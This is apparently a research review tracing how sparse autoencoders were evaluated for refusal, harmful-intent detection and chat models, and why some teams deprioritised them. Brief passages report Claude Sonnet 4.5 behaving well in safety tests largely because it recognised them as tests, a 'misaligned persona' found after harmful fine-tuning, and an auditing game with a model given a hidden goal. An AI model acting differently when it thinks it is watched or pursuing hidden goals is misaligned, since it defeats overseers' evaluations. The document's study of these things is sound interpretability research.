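Training on the same samples again cannot add a feature that is absent from them. Suppose a concept appears on average once in 100 million tokens. A sample of 400 million tokens would probably include it, with about a 2% chance of missing it, but would contain only about four examples. That is far too few for training to produce a latent for the concept, because such a latent would barely lower the average loss.

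Koriagin and colleagues also measured how many distinct activations an SAE needs. With about 32,000 latents on Llama-3.1 8B, reconstruction stopped improving much between 40 and 80 million activations. Average reconstruction can level off like this while a rare concept still has no latent. Kissane trained on 400 million tokens, well above that range, though he used another model and another type of SAE. His web-text SAE probably had enough data to do well on average, and adding more web text would not have helped much with refusal.

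### A change of mind

Kissane and his co-authors had hoped SAEs would be a general tool that researchers could train once and use for any interpretability task, but after these results they wrote that "this now seems much less likely". They were pleased that a simple fix worked, and recommended training an SAE on text from the relevant domain when a general one falls short.

That fix loses part of an SAE's advantage over a linear probe, because whoever trains the SAE has to know which domain to train on, though they still don't need to know which concepts to look for.

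They proposed two ways to get SAEs that work on many kinds of text, but left both for later work. Researchers could train extremely wide SAEs on diverse data, or find efficient ways to adapt an existing SAE to a new domain, for instance by fine-tuning it.

A reader asked whether a dataset could be too narrow, for example one made up only of refusals. The answer, offered as a guess, was that it could, because an SAE with few concepts to learn might use its spare latents for niche combinations of them. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it would make the dictionary harder to use.

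The study was small, using one chat model with half a billion parameters, one SAE per dataset and the standard ReLU design, which many researchers had already replaced with newer ones. The problem with web-text SAEs seems to hold more widely, because Krzyzanowski first noticed it in one from Gemma Scope, which was trained on a different model and uses a newer design. There is less evidence that chat data fixes the problem in larger models. Google DeepMind's team later ran its own test of chat-trained SAEs.

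### Have the two remedies worked?

The clearest use of adaptation is Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that they fine-tuned the base models' SAEs on the chat models' own answers to real user prompts instead of training SAEs for the chat models from scratch. They cite Kissane's July study in support of this approach.

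This combines the lessons of both posts by reusing the base SAE and changing the data. It also follows a suggestion Kissane made in November, that a model's own answers might work better than those in LmSys-Chat-1M, which come from many different models. It is not independent support, though, because Conmy and Nanda worked on both projects. McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs mainly on text like that used in pre-training, so their results provide little evidence of how well the adapted SAEs capture rare concepts from chats.

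*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is an example of the wide approach. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. That is 64 times as many latents and 340 times as much text as for Kissane's Qwen SAEs. They then applied the SAE to chat conversations with fine-tuned versions of the model and found latents for a "misaligned persona" that became more active after fine-tuning on harmful content. Reuse can therefore work at this scale for at least one concept that matters for safety, but few groups could afford to train such an SAE.

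How researchers feed in the data may matter as much as what it contains. They usually join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so a conversation can follow an unrelated one and the model's attention mixes the two. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye et al., 2025) compared three ways of training SAEs for chat models: web text in blocks, chat data in blocks, and chat data with each conversation kept separate.

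On Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the features learned from separate conversations met the study's standard for high quality. That is more than double the share from either method that put chat data in blocks (7.0% and 10.2%). Li and colleagues used only 41 million training tokens, about a tenth of what Kissane used, and the gap might shrink with more tokens.

Some SAEs are still trained only on web text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a set of SAEs trained only on educational web pages for Qwen3 models.

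### Why do base SAEs transfer at all?

In July, Kissane and his co-authors took the transfer as a sign that base and chat models have very similar residual streams. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that this explanation is incomplete. They trained SAEs on six base models, then applied them first to chat data and then to chat models. Switching to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. This agrees with Kissane's conclusion that data matters more than the model version, and the study covers more models and newer SAEs.

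They then ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version, and picked out the 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer, where the two activations differed most. The base SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well on these tokens, but with different latents. Only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing concepts become active and does not need to create new ones. On the other 83–87% of tokens, the similarity between the two models' activations may still be enough to explain why the SAEs transfer.

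Their case study on refusal is less convincing. In Gemma 2 2B, the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model strongly influenced refusal, but even their best combination left about 74% of the refusal direction unexplained. This matches Kissane's finding that an SAE trained on web text needs many latents to represent refusal. The case study can't show that fine-tuning added nothing new, because an SAE trained on the base model has no latents for new concepts. Galichin and colleagues also describe refusal as absent in base models, which conflicts with Kissane's 48%.

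Kissane's crosscoder was a more direct attempt to find what fine-tuning adds. Each latent has one activation strength but two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If one direction has almost no length, the latent seems to belong only to the other model. He trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using half web text and half chat logs. Most latents were shared, while about 225 looked specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Kissane and his co-authors said in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* that they did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma itself or from the training setup.

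Anthropic's researchers had found nearly equal numbers for their own models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues concluded, partly because of Kissane's result, that this balance probably came from their particular models or training and not from the method. They also found that latents specific to one model tend to be active far more often than shared ones and are harder to interpret.

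A more serious problem is that some of these latents are not specific to one model at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\right)$$

Suppose both models use a concept with strength 3 and directions of length 1. One shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 and reconstruct the activations equally well. Since the training loss is the same either way, training can split a shared concept into two latents that each look specific to one model. The penalty can also shrink the base model's direction to zero when the concept is present but weaker in that model.

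Minder and colleagues tested for this by checking how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. Most of those in their own crosscoder turned out not to be specific to the chat model. They also used cut-offs to classify 265 latents in Kissane's crosscoder as chat-only and 98 as base-only. Many of the 265 had the same faults, but some did seem specific to the chat model. BatchTopK, another way of enforcing sparsity, largely removed the problem. It keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so splitting one concept into two latents uses up an extra place.

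Kissane's counts therefore don't reliably measure what fine-tuning added. They may also miss real differences, because he left out Gemma's official chat format, and many of the genuine chat latents Minder and colleagues found are active mainly on its special tokens. Even a genuine chat-only latent is consistent with feature drift, since a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places.

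## How do his conclusions compare with the case for deprioritising SAE research?

Kissane's refusal study compared SAEs with other SAEs. A few months later, two of his co-authors, Conmy and Nanda, helped compare SAEs with a method that needs less compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results in March 2025, along with their decision to give SAE research a lower priority. Kissane was not one of the eight authors. He doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the decision, and his co-authors' later views can't be assumed to be his.

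### Detecting harmful intent

The team wanted a task that people outside interpretability care about and that might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. This is close to detecting refusal but not identical, since a prompt can be harmful even if the model complies. They had 4,046 training examples and another 3,850 "out of distribution" examples, which came from other datasets and included disguised requests of kinds absent from the training data.

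A linear probe draws on every entry of an activation, so it has plenty of room to learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team compared it with sparse probes, which use only $k$ latents:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{x}) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad |S| = k$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen latents, and training sets the weights $a_i$ and the constant $c$. In one method, the team chose the latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Kissane ranked latents for refusal the same way. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a few of them should detect harmful intent even when the style of prompt changes.

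The team found the opposite. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents failed to fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but generalised worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The write-up is not quite consistent about how much worse. The team writes "distinctly worse" in the summary, but in the detailed section they describe a gap that is mostly closed once a probe has five or more latents.

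The SAE lost information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the score fell by only 0.002 in distribution but by 0.048 out of distribution.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent for question marks separated the two classes well. The team noticed the problem by reading latents and then cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe.

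### Chat data closed half the gap

Google DeepMind had trained its original SAEs for Gemma's chat model much as Kissane trained his web-text SAE, without real chats. The team suspected that such SAEs were missing features specific to chat, so they tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones. Both improved the probes, "matching Kissane et al", and neither was clearly better.

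This extends his finding to a model 18 times larger and a newer SAE design, although the two projects share two authors. But chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. It helped the probe on the reconstruction even less, where the out-of-distribution loss shrank from 0.048 to 0.039.

The team also added the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's chat data, but this made no significant difference. Kissane's explanation is that harmful requests are rare in web text. If rarity were the whole problem, adding many such requests should have helped further. The measurements were noisy, so this is only weak evidence that something besides rarity accounts for the remaining gap.

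Kissane and his co-authors had written in November that domain-specific SAEs "basically just work". This has held up as a comparison among SAEs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that training only on medical text also improves reconstruction in that domain. But Kissane's design could not test whether a domain-specific SAE is the best tool for the job. He measured each SAE against the refusal direction, which itself comes from a method that takes little compute, a simple difference of averages. Because his test treated that method's output as the right answer, no SAE could have beaten it.

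### Probing, steering and unlearning

Smith and colleagues say that their own experiment alone would not have been enough to change course. They also relied on several other projects, the largest about probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), with Nanda as senior author, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page.

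They asked whether a researcher who already has standard probes gains anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option made average performance slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the researchers changed the style or language of the prompts, SAE probes often held up worse than ordinary ones. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate at all on the French translation.

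Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their tasks and found that much of the advantage came from comparing the probes with weak baselines.

| SAE probes use | Ordinary probes use | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | The last token | 2.2% |
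| Highest strength over all tokens | The last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these | The last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

They also compared eight SAE designs, from the ReLU type Kissane used to much newer ones. The newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant, so using one might not have changed his results on refusal much. The researchers caution that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of the model's features might not help a probe much.

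The main negative result on steering, which means pushing a model's output toward a chosen concept, came from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Fine-tuning and simply prompting the model both scored higher than SAEs.

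Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that this underestimated SAEs. They matched latents to concepts using forum posts that users had tagged by topic, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. SAEs then performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, but still worse than prompting. However, this improvement depends on labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

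The unlearning result came from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Suppressing a single latent could remove some of it with few side effects. Suppressing many removed knowledge of more topics, but did at least as much unwanted damage as an existing fine-tuning method. A reply, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), reports success from intervening only under certain conditions, but also reports that training SAEs and labelling their latents is slow and expensive.

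### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues argued from the overall pattern of results rather than from any single failure, since any one task might happen to suit SAEs badly. If SAEs were a big step forward, they reasoned, researchers should not have had such trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. The few clear successes looked niche or contrived to them. They also noted that SAEs miss some concepts and that some latents stay off when their concept is present. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" soon and might never be, and that the field was probably "somewhat over invested" in them.

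They expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour and did not think everyone should stop working on them. They said it was very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and they wanted future work to focus on those flaws instead of on small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity.

Kissane had already expressed much of this doubt in his 2024 posts. The June post's "far from a silver bullet" is close to the March update's conclusion that SAEs are unlikely to be a "magic bullet". But Kissane and his co-authors responded to each failure by suggesting better SAEs, either larger ones or ones trained on more suitable text. The DeepMind team tried the more suitable text, found it insufficient, and moved its effort elsewhere.

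### Do strong baselines count against SAEs?

Some people disagreed with the team's reading of its results. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga called the wider turn away from SAEs an overcorrection. Nanda, Conmy and two other interpretability researchers, Tom McGrath and Sam Marks, disagreed in more detail on X.

McGrath objected that learning without labels is the only way to discover something new, so a test on a concept chosen in advance misses the point. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with a clean latent for everything in the model, might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a question about classification more than about SAEs.

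He also thought the team was drawing too narrow a lesson. He didn't count a probe used purely as a classifier as interpretability, because researchers learn nothing from it about how the model works. When such a probe beats an SAE, he argued, the result mainly shows that the task needed less interpretability than people had assumed, and they should lower their estimate of the whole field.

Nanda replied that researchers need to detect harmful intent, so losing to a probe still counts against SAEs. A slightly lower score would not have bothered him, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept. Conmy agreed with most of what Marks said. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

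Another reader suggested that the SAE may have learned the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the labellers'. A probe trained on their labels would then outperform the SAE without being any closer to how the model represents harm. Kissane's result on refusal is harder to explain this way. His target came from the model's activations and is closely tied to its behaviour, yet a web-text SAE needed dozens of latents to approximate it.

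### Known concepts and unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, tried to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs. The bad results come from probing, steering and unlearning, where the method has to act on a concept that someone has already named. In the successful applications, researchers use SAEs to find the concepts, for example to learn what makes readers click on a headline.

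Nanda had reached a similar position by December 2025. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody expected, but said they do worse than simpler methods when the concept is already known. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from his team at Google DeepMind, gives an example. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in safety tests largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

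There is less evidence that SAEs are good at discovery than that they are poor at detection, because few studies compare them with other discovery methods. In one of the best-known successes, a 2025 auditing game, Marks and others gave a model a hidden goal and challenged researchers to find it. The DeepMind essay counts this among the achievements of SAEs, but notes that the players had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a "fancy semantic search". Marks also named semantic search as a strong baseline for the game.

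Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience. They found wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset using SAE latents, and later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal them. They still thought SAEs had an advantage, because an SAE can list many patterns while a probe finds only the strongest.

In an intermediate case, researchers can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. Marks thought most of the value of interpretability lay here, and put only about 35% of it in finding unexpected problems. His example was a classifier that wrongly relies on a person's gender. Researchers can remove the latents that look related to gender without collecting gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made the demonstration less impressive, and another commenter doubted that data isolating a concept would often be impossible to collect.

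Kissane used SAEs to find something new in one of his two main cases and to work with a known concept in the other. In the circuit study, the latents gave him an idea nobody had proposed, the role of "and", which he then tested without an SAE. Nanda and Peng's group recommend this use, although nobody has checked whether a simpler method would have led to the same idea. Refusal was a known concept with plenty of examples, so the later results give reason to expect that a simple direction would work better than an SAE.

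His refusal study also shows a problem with using SAEs for discovery. An SAE can only reveal concepts for which it has latents, and the web-text SAE had no good latent for harmful requests. Kissane noticed this because he already had the refusal direction to compare it with. A researcher looking for something unknown has no such reference and would not notice what the SAE lacks. Choosing suitable training data is therefore at least as important for discovery as for detection, and it is harder because researchers have to guess which data will contain what they are looking for.

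### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Anthropic continues to use SAEs in its safety work. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them "a valuable tool" for studying worrying behaviour. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model has done something concerning, look for important latents that were active, then use them to monitor other transcripts or trace the computation. This is mostly discovery, followed by detection using the latents found.

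Reading an SAE's latents is also laborious, because each token has its own set of active ones. A 500-token answer with an L0 of 50 yields 25,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave about 50 active latents per turn. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset used for Kissane's chat-log SAE. A judge model chose the new SAE's latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The new latents were worse for picking the right turn out of a set of ten, with 74% correct against 95% for the ordinary SAE. Like Kissane's study, this work compares one SAE with another.

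*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, gives advice close to Nanda's. It recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the goal is to predict something known, and trying simple activation directions before an SAE when the goal is to control a model's output. Individual neurons or attention heads may be enough to test a specific hypothesis about a computation. SAEs make more sense when researchers want a detailed vocabulary that they can reuse across many questions.

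The survey includes results from a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from ordinary activations, without an SAE, scored 84.5, while one computed the same way from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference.

Newer work also casts doubt on the measurements that Kissane and other researchers have used to judge SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. In probes with five latents, the frozen versions came within 3–8% of the fully trained ones. Their effect on the model's loss was also only modestly worse, so a good score for loss recovered is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the directions a model uses. Kissane's main finding about "and" is less affected by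 this problem, because he confirmed it by swapping the model's own activations.
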